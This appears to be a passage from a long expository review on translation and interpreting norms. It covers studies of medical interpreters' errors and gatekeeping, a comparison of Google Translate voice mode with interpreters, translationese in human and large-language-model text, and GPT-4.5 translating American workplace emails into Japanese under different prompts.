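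Labaf, Shahvaraninasab and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, found only about three errors per visit. They recorded 20 Azeri-speaking patients in Tehran emergency departments who spoke no Persian and had relatives interpret for them. Two Azeri-speaking doctors listened to the recordings, and one counted 61 errors while the other counted 66. Part of the difference from Flores must come from the method. The relatives knew they were to translate everything and add nothing, and each interview was a 15-minute medical history. The doctors also tallied errors without writing down the words, so they probably missed many small omissions.

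Omissions were the most common error in Flores's 2003 study, but in Tehran additions outnumbered omissions by 41 to 14. Labaf and colleagues link the additions to how much relatives know about the patient. All the relatives who lived with the patient added something to the patient's answers, compared with 30% of those who lived elsewhere. Labaf and colleagues write that about half of the errors were important, but the share in their table is just over a third.

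### Keeping to the clinic's agenda

A wrong dose can kill someone, but it doesn't push the patient toward anybody's norms. Christie's answer about the first baby, by contrast, was accurate and would hardly trouble someone coding errors, yet an interpreter who does this all day is deciding which questions patients get to answer. Hsieh objects to error counts for a related reason. Two identical omissions can have different motives, such as saving the doctor's time or covering up somebody's bad behaviour, and counting both as "omissions" hides the difference.

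In *The interpreter as institutional gatekeeper* (2000), the linguist Brad Davidson examined the work of hospital interpreters in internal medicine interviews between Spanish-speaking patients and English-speaking doctors in the United States. Diagnosis depends on deciding which of a patient's remarks are relevant. Davidson found that interpreters made some of those decisions themselves, so recent immigrants had one more gatekeeper to get past. According to the abstract of the 2009 reprint, interpreters tend to side with the institution, often at the expense of the patient's voice, and their main priority is to keep the interview "on track" and the doctor on schedule.

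Hsieh (2007), in *Interpreters as co-diagnosticians*, found much the same among the interpreters in the Midwest. They adopted the provider's goals, edited what patients said to give it a medical emphasis, asked their own questions, helped with diagnostic tasks, and volunteered medical information. This sometimes helped. One interpreter discovered that a treatment had failed because the provider didn't know the patient had diabetes. Another, who had no medical training, said that, given the chance, she would have discouraged a first-time mother from bringing in her baby because "it was not a big deal", which is a medical opinion. The interpreters justified this work by calling themselves members of the health care team. Hsieh warns that such work puts patients' privacy, their treatment and their relationship with the doctor at risk.

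Yet in the interviews, 21 of the 26 interpreters described themselves as conduits, neutral channels that pass on everything, rather than as gatekeepers. Their training had taught them to see their role this way. An interpreter who believes this may find it hard to notice how much they leave out.

### Pain, distress and bad news

The Hmong are a people from Southeast Asia and southern China, many of whom settled in Wisconsin and neighbouring states as refugees. Ta, Yang and colleagues analysed 27 recorded consultations in Wisconsin primary care clinics for *Interpretation inaccuracies in pain communication between Hmong patients and clinicians* (2025). Every patient described pain by telling stories, 93 in all. A story could be as short as saying that their back hurt at night and they had to get up and massage it. Patients showed how bad the pain was by drawing out a vowel, raising their voice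 or repeating a word.

Interpreters summarised the stories, left parts out, and often failed to convey what the patient's voice had expressed. Ta and colleagues think clinicians may have missed chances to show empathy as a result. This seems likely, because a clinician who hears only that the patient's back hurts at night has less to respond to. Ta and colleagues also cite earlier research in which interpreters regularly left out remarks that invited sympathy or made them stronger or weaker. But only four interpreters took part in the Wisconsin study, and the researchers, most of whom speak Hmong, had to judge for themselves what was lost.

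Vocal emphasis is hard to translate, even for a willing interpreter. To convey a drawn-out Hmong vowel, the interpreter may need an English adverb and has to guess which one. *When Distress Goes Unseen* points out that research on medical interpreting has focused more on symptoms, diagnoses and instructions than on how patients feel about being ill.

The evidence on bad news is thinner. In family conferences about gravely ill patients, Pham and colleagues found that professional interpreters altered 55% of the exchanges, and that 78% of the alterations could have had clinical consequences. An alteration could be an omission or an addition, in either direction, so these figures do not show that interpreters made the news sound better than it was.

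*What is needed in culturally competent healthcare systems?* quotes interpreters in Australia who described families hiding a diagnosis or prognosis from a parent. One said that "they don't want their loved one to know what's exactly going on". If the doctor then tells the patient the prognosis, an interpreter who translates it fully and accurately applies the hospital's norm that patients should know, while one who stays vague applies the family's norm, which the patient may not share.

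Patients' own explanations of why they are ill probably get lost in the same way as pain stories. An interpreter who edits to emphasize medical information has little reason to keep a remark about, say, a spirit or a family quarrel. This is an inference from Davidson's and Hsieh's findings, and nobody in these studies counted how often interpreters passed such explanations on.

### Explaining culture openly

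Once, while Paula and Christie were waiting alone for a provider, Paula complained that she had been drinking chilled water in the hospital. By Chinese custom, women drink only hot water after giving birth. Paula had told the nurse that she didn't want ice, and the nurse had brought cold water without it. Christie told her that the hospital had hot water and taught her to ask for it in English.

Even an accurate translation of "I don't want ice" would not have solved this, because the nurse didn't know the custom. This is a reason to use interpreters who also explain customs. The Cross Cultural Health Care Program, a leading American trainer of interpreters, recognises "cultural broker" as a legitimate role, along with conduit, clarifier and advocate, and advises interpreters to choose the least invasive role that works. Kids New to Canada's *Using Interpreters in Health Care Settings* also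 favours "cultural interpreters", who help everyone understand the meaning behind the words and assist the conversation without leading it.

Christie explained only to Paula, so the hospital would presumably still offer iced water to the next Chinese mother. Some interpreters do the reverse and explain only to the doctor. In *Physician perceptions of the types of roles interpreters play*, a doctor describes interpreters who take him aside after a visit and begin, "just so you know, sometimes I see…" He appreciates it, but the patient isn't there to hear the explanation or dispute it, as they would be if the interpreter explained openly to both.

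Many in the profession object even to that. According to NCIHC's *Role of the Health Care Interpreter*, a working paper from the US council for medical interpreters, no other issue caused as much controversy when the field was organising itself. One objection is that nobody asked the interpreter to do it. A Vietnamese or Polish interpreter knows a good deal about the patient's country but perhaps nothing about this patient, who may have grown up elsewhere or dislike the custom. In *Challenges of Joint Crisis Plans with Migrant Patients*, a study of agreements on how to handle future psychiatric crises, interpreters were willing to describe how their communities see psychiatry if staff asked, but one refused to explain the plan itself because that was "up to the doctor".

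Clinicians also lose track of who is saying what. A geriatrician in *Clinician-interpreter collaboration in multilingual dementia assessments* recalled saying one short sentence and hearing the interpreter talk for "quite a while". In a memory test this is a serious problem, because a hint from the interpreter can change the result.

An interpreter can address some of these objections by telling both sides that a custom might be involved and letting the patient say whether it is. This protects the patient from a stereotype better than telling the doctor privately does. But it takes time, and the interpreters Davidson observed were trying to keep the doctor on schedule.

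### Google Translate's voice mode

Free clinics often can't pay interpreters and use a translation app on a phone instead. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 14 passages of doctors' speech from recorded outpatient visits. The passages averaged 78.5 words and included fillers such as "ah" and "um". Early in 2026 an investigator read each passage aloud to the app, once for each of six languages. Human interpreters interpreted the same passages from the original recordings. Professional translators who had not seen the English then translated everything back, and researchers compared the results with the originals. A clinician who did not know which version was which judged whether the mistakes mattered medically.

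| Language | App: passages with a clinically significant error (of 14) | Interpreter: passages with a clinically significant error (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| All | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |

Some mistakes were harmless, such as "swelling" for "cyst", but others reversed the meaning. "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" came back as "If you don't have a headache every morning", which could lead a patient to take a medicine on the wrong days. An explanation of autoimmune disease, in which the body attacks itself, came back as advice about "self-prevention". Feinberg and colleagues also found omissions and garbled names of medicines.

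The results in the table depend heavily on the individual interpreter. The Amharic interpreter made three of the four human errors and, by the stricter measure of exact wording, did worse than the app, with 9 wrong passages to the app's 6. All the interpreters had taken a four-week course, but none had national certification, so more highly trained ones might have widened the gap. The gap may also be exaggerated, because the app was given a re-reading rather than the doctor's own speech, and back-translation can introduce mistakes. The sample was small, and the same 14 passages were used for every language. The paper's abstract and results section give different test statistics, though the app is significantly worse in both. The study tested only Google Translate, so the error rates don't carry over to newer AI systems.

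For the question of norms, the larger limitation is that all the speech came from doctors. The researchers did not test the app on a patient's account of pain. They scored wording and clinical meaning but did not separately measure how gentle or blunt the doctor sounded. An app has no schedule to keep and would not have answered for Paula, but it also would not have asked whether she wanted to bring up the baby's weight.

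US rules treat written and spoken language differently. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health care, and a 2024 Department of Health and Human Services rule under that section applies to providers that receive federal funds. They must have a qualified human translator review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original is complex, technical or non-literal. Discharge instructions would normally need this review. Nobody can review a live conversation before the patient hears it, and the rule requires providers to offer a qualified interpreter to patients who need spoken interpreting.

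### The institution's norms or the country's

The human interpreters in these studies mostly enforced the norms of the clinic. They wanted short answers, in the order of the doctor's questions, about things that bear on a diagnosis. English-speaking patients face the same expectations, though they can hear when the doctor cuts them off. National culture is a poor explanation for why the interpreters in Wisconsin shortened patients' stories about pain, because someone who can interpret from Hmong presumably understands why a patient describes getting up at night.

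Hospital norms and American norms are hard to separate completely in an American hospital, because some norms are both. The hospital expects patients to speak up, ask questions and complain if necessary. Interpreters who took the patient's side also taught these habits. One coached a Spanish-speaking father to ask the doctor about the diagnosis, alternative treatments and long-term effects. Another offered to take a patient to the complaints office. None of these researchers compared interpreted visits with same-language visits in several countries, which would show how much of this is common to hospitals in general.

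The recordings contain only a hint about whether patients keep what they learn. When Christie said "hot water" in English, Paula repeated it. Paula was learning the hospital's way of asking for something so that she could keep following a Chinese custom.

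## Traces of the source language in human, machine and AI text

Some changes made in translation show up only when someone counts words over many pages. In 1986 the Swedish linguist Martin Gellerstam described how Swedish novels translated from English differ from original Swedish writing, and introduced the term translationese. English speakers often put an adjective before a noun that adds little meaning, as in "a silly thing happened". Swedish writers prefer a pronoun, as in *något fånigt hände* ("something silly happened"). According to *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026), translators from English use the noun version, *en fånig sak hände*, more often than Swedish authors do. Gellerstam did not think translationese was generally a sign of poor translation, and someone reading one of these novels would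 probably not notice it.

### Carry-over and conformity

Gellerstam's example is a case of carry-over. The translation scholar Gideon Toury treated carry-over as a general tendency. He also described an opposite tendency, in which translators replace unusual choices in the original with habitual ones from the receiving language. In 1993 Mona Baker argued that translated texts tend to be more explicit than their originals, simpler in vocabulary and syntax, and more conventional in style.

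Suppose German writers use *auch* ("also" or "too") eight times per thousand words and English writers use the equivalent words four times (these figures are invented). A translator into German who carries over English habits might use *auch* six times. One who conforms to German habits would use it eight times, and one who exaggerates them might use it nine times.

If German speakers adopted the habits that translations carry over from English, German would move toward English, as with the refusals. When the same thing happens in Spanish, Greek and Dutch, those languages also move toward one another, because they all move toward English. Conformity instead makes each language more uniform, since rare words and odd constructions disappear from translated books. Baker's explicitness and simplicity could have a third effect, because they don't depend on which two languages are involved. If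 translators everywhere make texts a little plainer, readers everywhere get more of a style that belongs to translation itself. That effect would resemble the effect of the intermediary that writes every refusal at 0.8.

Researchers can separate these tendencies by comparing translations into one language from several others. Moshe Koppel and Noam Ordan did this in 2011 and found that a computer could identify which language a text had been translated from. Conformity alone can't explain that, because it would make all the translations look alike.

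### Translationese as a response to difficulty

Translators may leave traces of the source language because translating is hard. Kunilovskaya (2026), in *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty*, tested the idea that translationese is a sensible trade-off, in which translators struggling with a sentence put accurate content ahead of natural phrasing.

The data were speeches from the European Parliament in English and German, with their official written translations and simultaneous interpretations. A classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort items into groups, gave each short segment a probability of being a translation. Kunilovskaya then tried to predict that probability from 22 indicators of difficulty. Some described the structure of the source sentence. Another was the entropy of the available translations:

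*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of times translators chose a particular translation of a word. If everyone translates the word the same way, *H* is 0. If four translations are equally common, *H* is 2 bits, and the translator has more to decide.

Difficulty explained between 6% and 21% of the variation. It explained the most in written translation from English into German, and never more than 10% from German into English. On single segments, the classifier scored only about 56 to 61 on a scale where guessing would score about 50, so much of the variation was probably noise. The low percentages are therefore weaker evidence against the idea than they seem.

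Unexpectedly, more complex source sentences went with more translationese in written translation but less in interpreting. Kunilovskaya suggests that interpreters have no time to reproduce a complicated structure, so they rephrase it more simply and naturally. That is plausible, given how much interpreters in the same Parliament leave out.

The classifiers did better on whole documents, and better on German (82 to 84) than on English (74 to 76). So English seems to leave clearer traces in translated German than German does in translated English, although the chosen features may also suit German better. If carry-over makes the two languages converge, German probably changes more than English.

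### AI models writing in German, Spanish, Greek and Pashto

When an AI model writes directly in German, it has no source text to translate. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, tested whether such text resembles a translation anyway.

Valentini and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each language, using only human writing and human translations. For German, they used 8,000 passages from the European Parliament's records, each about 2,000 words and punctuation marks long, half originally written in German and half translated from English. The classifier weights each feature of a passage, adds up the results, and labels the passage translated if the total is above a threshold. The features included the frequency of each function word (small grammatical words such as articles and conjunctions),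 common sequences of parts of speech, sentence length, and variety of vocabulary. They avoided features based on meaning, so that a subject that came up more in English speeches would not count as evidence of translation. On human passages not used in training, the German classifier was right 99.8% of the time.

They then gave two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, the opening sentence of a statement to the Parliament and asked them to continue it in the same style. For comparison, they had both models translate human speeches from English.

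| Text | German: classed as translated | Spanish: classed as translated |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly by Gemini | 60.2% | 56.6% |
| Written directly by Llama | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| Translated from English by Gemini | 100% | 99.6% |
| Translated from English by Llama | 100% | 95.3% |

The 60.2% is a share of passages, not of the words in each passage. Many passages looked translated even when the models had written them directly, but far fewer than when the models were translating.

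AI text might have oddities of its own that a classifier with only two categories mistakes for translation. Valentini and colleagues checked this by having the models write in English too. The classifier also labelled some of those passages "translated", though fewer than in German or Spanish. When the researchers repeated the test on a smaller corpus that contains only speeches by confirmed native speakers, the classifier found little or no translationese in the models' English, while the rate for German was 18 to 26 percentage points higher than for English. The difference between German and English therefore remained, but the German rates must have been well below 60%, so the exact figure evidently depends on the corpus.

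The prompts may also have contributed. Native speakers wrote the German and Spanish instructions in their own words to keep translationese out of them. But the opening sentences appear to have been translated from English speeches, so a model that continued "in the same style" may have been imitating a translated sentence.

The rates were lower in Greek and in Pashto, an Iranian language with around 50 million speakers and little text online. This is surprising, because one would expect a model to rely on English most in the languages it has the least training text for. Valentini and colleagues suggest this is because Greek and Pashto have freer word order, or because German and Spanish are similar enough to English for English patterns to carry over. The Pashto result is less certain, because the classifier was right only 87.5% of the time and some of the Wikipedia articles used as native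 Pashto may have been translations.

### Common words and conspicuous ones

*Auch* ("also") had the largest weight in the German classifier, at −0.327, so frequent use of it strongly suggests original German. *Äußerst* ("extremely") had a weight of +0.200, which points toward translation. The models largely avoided *äußerst*, but they used *auch* more like translators than like German speakers.

Valentini and colleagues think this results from how developers train models on human preferences. People who rate a model's answers will mark one down for a strange word, but hardly anyone would mark one down for having too few *auch*s.

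A native German speaker who read a sample of single sentences flagged none of Gemini's as translated and 37.5% of Llama's. In Spanish the figure was 28.6% for both models. Each language's sample had only 60 sentences, spread over all the kinds of text, so these percentages appear to be three sentences out of eight and two out of seven. The readers had also co-written the paper.

The classifier had 2,000-token passages, while the reader judged single sentences, and nobody can tell from one sentence that a writer uses *auch* too rarely. Even a much larger sample would therefore not show that the reader was right and the classifier wrong. The reader's judgement still suggests that any translationese Gemini produces in German is hard to see.

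A classifier can also misjudge text because of a habit unrelated to translation. Llama used the Spanish article *el* less than half as often as Gemini or human writers. Frequent use of *el* counts as a sign of translation, so Llama's Spanish looked more native than it otherwise would have. The classifier even labeled the speeches Llama wrote directly in Spanish as translated more often than its English speeches that had been put through Google Translate.

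### English inside the models

One explanation for these results is that the models in some sense work in English and translate at the end. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, looked for this inside Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. They gave the model a few French words with their Chinese translations, then *fleur* ("flower"), which it had to translate as 花.

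A language model computes its answer in a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into a word. Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the output of earlier layers into words in the same way. They found nothing recognizable in the first half of the layers. Then "flower" became the most likely word, and the Chinese word for it, 花, overtook it only in the last few layers.

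Much of the information in the middle layers had no bearing on which word came next, so Wendler and colleagues proposed that the model works with concepts that are "biased toward English", for which an English word is the nearest label. They did not conclude that the model translated *fleur* into English and then into Chinese.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, extended the work to whole sentences. When Llama 3.1 wrote in French about a boat on a lake, the nouns for water, lake and sun appeared in English in the middle layers, but small words such as *du* and *le* did not. Gemma 2 passed 71% of its words through English when writing Mandarin, compared with 41% for Aya 23, which its developers had trained on 23 languages.

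Schut and colleagues also tried to push models toward a topic. They computed the difference between a model's internal states for two kinds of sentence, then added it to the model's internal states as it wrote. This worked better with English sentences than with sentences in the output language, so the English-like states seem to influence what the model writes.

Newer work suggests that the English bias is smaller than it first appeared. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied several methods to the same internal states. With the logit lens, they found a lot of English. With another method, which compares a state with those typical of each language, they found much less English and more of the language in use. English was also weaker in models with more multilingual training. They conclude that none of these methods directly reveals a single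 internal language.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) and *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) both describe a shared space in the middle of the model, where different languages have similar representations before the model turns them into words of a particular language. The second study puts English at the centre of this space and reports that Japanese and Korean did not fully merge with the other languages.

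The internal-English explanation does not fit the classifier results well. Function words are among the classifier's main evidence, but in Llama 3.1 and Aya most articles and prepositions did not pass through English. Perhaps choosing nouns and verbs by way of English also leads a model to an English sentence structure with no place for *auch*, though nobody has shown this. The explanation also does not easily account for the low rates for Greek and Pashto.

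### Translated text in the training data

The other explanation is simpler. The models learned German partly from translated German, and they write what they learned.

*Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) shows that training data alone can have such an effect. Kunz trained 24 small models from scratch, each on English text that another AI system had translated from a different language. The models were trained only on English, so they could not have been translating internally. All of them predicted native English less well than a model trained on native English. They also predicted translations from another language slightly better when its syntax was similar to that of their own source language. This correlation was weak (about −0.25), but it means that some trace of the source language survived both the translation and the training. Kunz measured what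 the models predicted, not what they wrote.

Valentini and colleagues use this explanation for Greek and Pashto. English is often translated to and from German and Spanish, so models presumably see more translated text in those two languages. But Thompson and colleagues (2024), cited by Kunz, found that machine translation makes up an especially large share of web text in languages with little text online. If so, models should have seen plenty of translated Pashto. Both explanations may be partly right. The obvious way to find out would be to study models whose training data is public, as Valentini and colleagues suggest.

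The evidence that training is a cause is better for models that are actually translating. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked expert translators to mark unnatural passages in translations from English into Chinese and from German into English. They counted a document as translationese if more than a fifth of it was marked. In one comparison, 43% of GPT-4's translations met this standard, but only 25% did after GPT-4 was told to polish them. Asking for natural style in the original request didn't reliably help, and in one case the rate rose from 50% to 53%.

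GPT-4 could thus write more naturally but didn't when asked to translate. Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was the examples from which models learn to translate. They had experts check 500 examples from a widely used training set, and by the same standard 40% of the English–Chinese ones and 34% of the German–English ones were translationese. They then trained one model on the original examples and another on examples GPT-4 had polished. Three translators ranked the second model's output as more natural. A third model, trained on GPT-4's unpolished translations, did little better than the first, so GPT-4's involvement alone doesn't explain the improvement.

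In one German sentence, some amplifiers *warten mit einer Authentizität auf*, meaning they offer authenticity. The model trained on the original examples translated the verb without its final *auf*, which changes its meaning, and wrote that the amplifiers "wait with an authenticity". The model trained on polished examples wrote that they "deliver a level of authenticity".

This qualifies Yamada's remark that users of generative AI can ask for whatever style they like, since with GPT-4 a request for natural style worked less well than a second pass over the text. Li and colleagues judged naturalness partly by how predictable a text is to a language model, and always preferring predictable wording could replace traces of the source language with excessive conformity. This doesn't seem to have happened in their experiment, since the polished training data slightly increased the share of content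 words and made sentence lengths follow the original less closely.

### Vocabulary and similarity between models

Translations that conform more should have a smaller vocabulary. In *Diversity and Homogenisation in Generative AI Translation*, Shterionov, van Helleman and Vanmassenhove (2026) had four AI models translate 1,000 English sentences each of news, poetry and literature into Dutch. The table gives the number of different dictionary words in each version.

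| Kind of text | Human Dutch | mBART | Jamba 1.5 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 3,959 | 3,516 | 3,744 | 3,697 | 3,730 |
| Poetry | 2,138 | 1,814 | 1,975 | 1,971 | 1,972 |
| Literature | 3,578 | 3,490 | 3,714 | 3,675 | 3,713 |

The models used a narrower range of words than the human text in news and poetry, but in literature all except mBART, an older type of system, used a wider range. So AI translation doesn't always narrow vocabulary. The poetry comparison is also unfair to the models, because they worked from English translations but were compared with the original Dutch poems.

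In each row, Jamba, GPT-4o and DeepSeek are within about 50 words of one another, though their designs differ considerably. Shterionov and colleagues also trained a classifier to guess who had produced a sentence. It recognized human Dutch more reliably than the output of these three models, which it had trouble telling apart. They then had a program sort the sentences into five groups without guidance, and it spread human and AI sentences across the groups in nearly the same proportions. The proportions matched even more closely among the newer models, which Shterionov and colleagues take as further evidence that these models are similar, but the groups were so poorly separated that the match adds little evidence.

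If models really are this alike, their habits would not cancel out as interpreters' do. But the experiments included only one human version of each sentence. Three Dutch translators working from the same English might also have produced similar texts, so it is unclear how unusual the models' agreement is. Shterionov and colleagues write that their experiments do not settle whether language models homogenize language.

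Losses could add up if models are trained on earlier models' output. Shterionov and colleagues describe a simulation by Aranberri and Pascual (2025), who trained a series of translation systems, each on the output of the one before. Vocabulary shrank at first and then kept shrinking much more slowly, while the variety of word forms stayed fairly stable.

### From word frequencies to norms

Most of these measurements concern wording rather than norms. A German speaker would not think a colleague rude for using *auch* six times per thousand words instead of eight. Speakers also use *auch* as a particle to appeal to what the listener already knows or accepts, and losing that use might make German slightly less friendly, but the classifier counts both uses together.

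Other wordings do carry a norm. The Swedish dataset by Kunz and colleagues contains 600 lines of English subtitles, chosen because an older translation system, OPUS-MT, had translated them awkwardly. In one, a character says "Why don't you go get some sleep?" out of concern. OPUS-MT's version, "Go to sleep", reads more like an order. GPT-5 translated the line word for word, but in Swedish that sounds like a request for an explanation. Kunz and colleagues suggest a sentence meaning roughly "Shouldn't you go and try sleeping a little?"

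The mitigation in the English line lies in "why don't you", and it is lost when the phrase is translated literally. A translator can therefore carry over English phrasing without the English norm, which complicates the simple model of the four policies, where carry-over leaves the politeness of a message unchanged. If Swedes heard the literal version often enough, they might come to accept it as friendly advice. Swedish would then have borrowed an English phrase without any change in its speakers' ideas about how to treat a tired friend.

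Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025), in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, counted words that bear more closely on norms: positive words, negative words, and epistemic words, which express how certain a speaker is and often soften a claim. Their texts included press conferences that Russian presidents gave at international summits between 2000 and 2015. The Russian transcripts contained fewer emotional words than is typical of Russian media texts. The official English translation and Google Translate's version both matched the frequencies typical of English. Comstock and colleagues conclude that translation adjusts the frequency of such words to the habits of the receiving language, which would be adaptation. But they took their Russian baseline from media texts and their English one from Google's general Ngrams corpus, so part of the contrast may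 come from the difference in genre.

They also compared human translations of three classic Russian novels with Google Translate's. The machine used a narrower range of epistemic words than the novelists, and the human translators used a slightly wider one. But the machine used its few epistemic words more often, so the narrower range doesn't imply a loss of mitigation. A character who always says "perhaps", and never "possibly" or "it may be", is more repetitive but just as cautious.

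Counting words also fails to measure norms in other ways. No list of polite or cautious words would include "difficult", the word that softens the Japanese refusal of a Thursday dinner. People have to judge whether a message has lost its politeness by reading all of it in its setting. None of these studies measured moral norms.

They also don't show whether readers adopt the traces, such as whether German scientists pick up English conventions from translated articles. Readers may most easily adopt the traces they don't notice, because they wouldn't think to resist them. When a translation sounds rude, however, people are more likely to complain about the translator than to change their own manners.

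## American workplace emails translated into Japanese

Tenzer and colleagues used human readers rather than word lists to study American workplace emails translated into Japanese. A trained coder marked the polite, direct and softening phrases in each email, and 50 native speakers rated the tone.

Employees of a large technology company, all native speakers of American English, wrote five emails about fictional events, wording them as they naturally would to a supervisor. In the emails, the employees ask for a deadline extension, decline an event outside working hours, object to an unrealistic timeline, apologize for sending incorrect data, and thank the supervisor for approving a proposal. GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's most advanced model for writing, translated each email once with each of three prompts.

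### Japanese etiquette in the prompts

The plain prompt only asked GPT-4.5 to translate the email into Japanese. The recipient prompt told it to act as a translator who knows Japanese business etiquette, explained that an American subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and asked for a polite, natural-sounding tone. The etiquette prompt added the etiquette rules to all of this.

Many of the rules concern *keigo*, or honorific speech, which *J-UniMorph* (2024), a dataset of Japanese word forms, divides into polite, respectful and humble forms. English uses "go" where Japanese has several forms. The plain verb is *iku*, and its ordinary polite form is *ikimasu*. A speaker uses the respectful *irasshaimasu* to raise a boss who is going, and the humble *mairimasu* to lower themselves when they are the one going.

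The prompt also explained that a Japanese business email begins with the superior's family name and title, followed by a formula such as *osewa ni natte orimasu* (roughly, "thanks for your continued support"). It ends with a formula that asks for the reader's goodwill, followed by the writer's full name. The prompt told the model that Japanese employees avoid direct refusals, show humility, and apologize more often when they impose on a superior. The apology may come before the imposition, as in the English "I'm sorry to trouble you, but".

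### A request for two more days

The employee who needs an extension addresses the supervisor by first name and writes "I'm writing to request a two-day extension". The report is late because an online dashboard is out of date, and the colleague who runs it has promised to update it within 24 hours. The employee apologizes for any inconvenience and offers to learn the dashboard's schedule and plan future reports around it.

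Suppose the supervisor is Hiroshi Ogawa. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 kept first names and added only a general suffix, which would give "Hiroshi-san" or "Hiroshi-sama". With the recipient prompt, it switched to family names, as in "Ogawa-san". With the etiquette prompt, it also used the job title, as in "Ogawa-buchō", and put the sender's full name at the end of the email.

GPT-4.5 also added *watashi no kakunin busoku*, "my failure to check properly", to the explanation for the request. The American had blamed the dashboard. In the Japanese, the employee admits a fault that the English at most hints at through the offer to learn the dashboard's schedule, which a more careful employee might have known.

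GPT-4.5 was following its prompt, which called for humility and more frequent apologies. Ogawa might also read the phrase as a courtesy and think no worse of the sender. But if the email later reached an American manager through another translator, "my failure to check properly" could look like the employee's own explanation for the late report.

### Changes across the five emails

Tenzer and colleagues coded the emails for formality, directness and mitigation, using a scheme by Dániel Kádár and Juliane House. Formality includes names and titles. Directness includes who does the action in a sentence ("Could I borrow your notes?" or "Could you lend me your notes?") and how openly the sentence states its purpose, from an explicit request to a mild hint. Mitigation includes softening words, supporting sentences such as reasons, and intensifiers, because "terribly sorry" is more polite than "sorry".

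The lead author and a Japanese research assistant both coded the English emails and resolved their disagreements. The assistant coded the Japanese translations, and the two discussed phrases that seemed particular to Japanese. The table shows some of the counts, totaled across all five emails.

| Feature | English originals | Plain prompt | Recipient prompt | Etiquette prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
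| First names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Family names | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Phrasing centred on "I" | 19 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Thanking in advance and similar pressure to agree | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Apology before an imposition | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Self-deprecation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Intensifiers | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |

Even with the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 dropped every "I", as Japanese writers normally do, and twice put an apology before an imposition without being told to. The American habits it kept were first names and phrases such as "Thank you very much for your understanding", which thank the supervisor for agreeing before the supervisor has agreed. Both are grammatical in Japanese, so the model did not have to change them.

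Directness barely changed under any prompt. Openly stated wishes became slightly rarer and hedged requests slightly more common, but the coders found only four to six relevant phrases in each set of five emails, too few to detect anything but a large shift. The result is still surprising because the etiquette prompt told GPT-4.5 to avoid direct refusals. A model asked to translate may be less likely to soften a refusal than to add names, honorifics and apologies. Those additions leave the request intact, whereas changing "I can't" to "it is a little difficult" risks losing the refusal.

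If this pattern holds more widely, a Japanese manager would receive emails that use Japanese courtesies but are as direct as American ones. Nobody has tested this, but such emails might spread directness more effectively than emails addressed to "Hiroshi" without an honorific, since the manager would have less reason to think of them as foreign.

### Ratings by Japanese readers

The 50 native speakers, 41 of them women, read all 15 translations in random order without seeing the English originals. On two scales from 1 to 7, they rated how appropriate the politeness, directness and formality were, and whether they would go along with the email.

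| Prompt | Appropriateness | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Recipient | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Etiquette | 5.83 | 5.64 |

For appropriateness, both longer prompts did significantly better than the plain one, but the difference between the longer two (0.11) was not significant. For willingness to comply, only the difference between the plain and etiquette prompts (0.23) was significant. Tenzer and colleagues also write that readers agreed more with one another as the prompts grew more detailed, but the standard deviations for appropriateness (0.83, 0.91 and 0.84) don't support this.

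These effects are small. The total gain in appropriateness, 0.31 points, is about a fifth of the distance between the plain translation's score and the top of the scale. The plain translations were already in polite Japanese, so readers may have found "Hiroshi-san" odd but not offensive. The averages also cover all five emails, including the thank-you note, which gives the reader little to comply with, so any effect on the refusal could be larger than the average. But each reader saw three versions of every email, which probably made the differences more noticeable than they would be to a manager who receives only one.

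Most of the improvement came with the recipient prompt, which contained no etiquette rules. The study's counts add up to five softening words or constructions in the translations from this prompt and nine in those from the plain prompt, yet readers preferred the translations with fewer. They may have cared more about the form of address and the general register than about the amount of softening. The etiquette prompt then raised self-deprecation from one instance to three, but the further improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The study can't show which phrases readers liked, because many things changed at once, but it gives little reason to think the invented admission of fault was worth making.

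### Speaking for the sender

Tenzer and colleagues asked Japanese readers whether they liked the translations, but did not ask the American employees whether they would have signed them. An employee who reads no Japanese would not know about the admission. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, a 2026 audit of AI adaptations of maths problems for other cultures, warns of a related difficulty, that reviewers have to find subtle errors in fluent, plausible text. Such errors in a translated email would be harder to notice than clumsy wording.

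Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, found signs of a more general trade-off between fluency and faithfulness. In 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels, those that read more like text originally written in English tended to be less faithful to their source. This was true of human translators and Google Translate, but the relationship was weaker and often not significant for TranslateGemma, a newer AI translator. However, they measured faithfulness with an automatic score, and such scores can be low for a good adaptation because it departs from the original wording.

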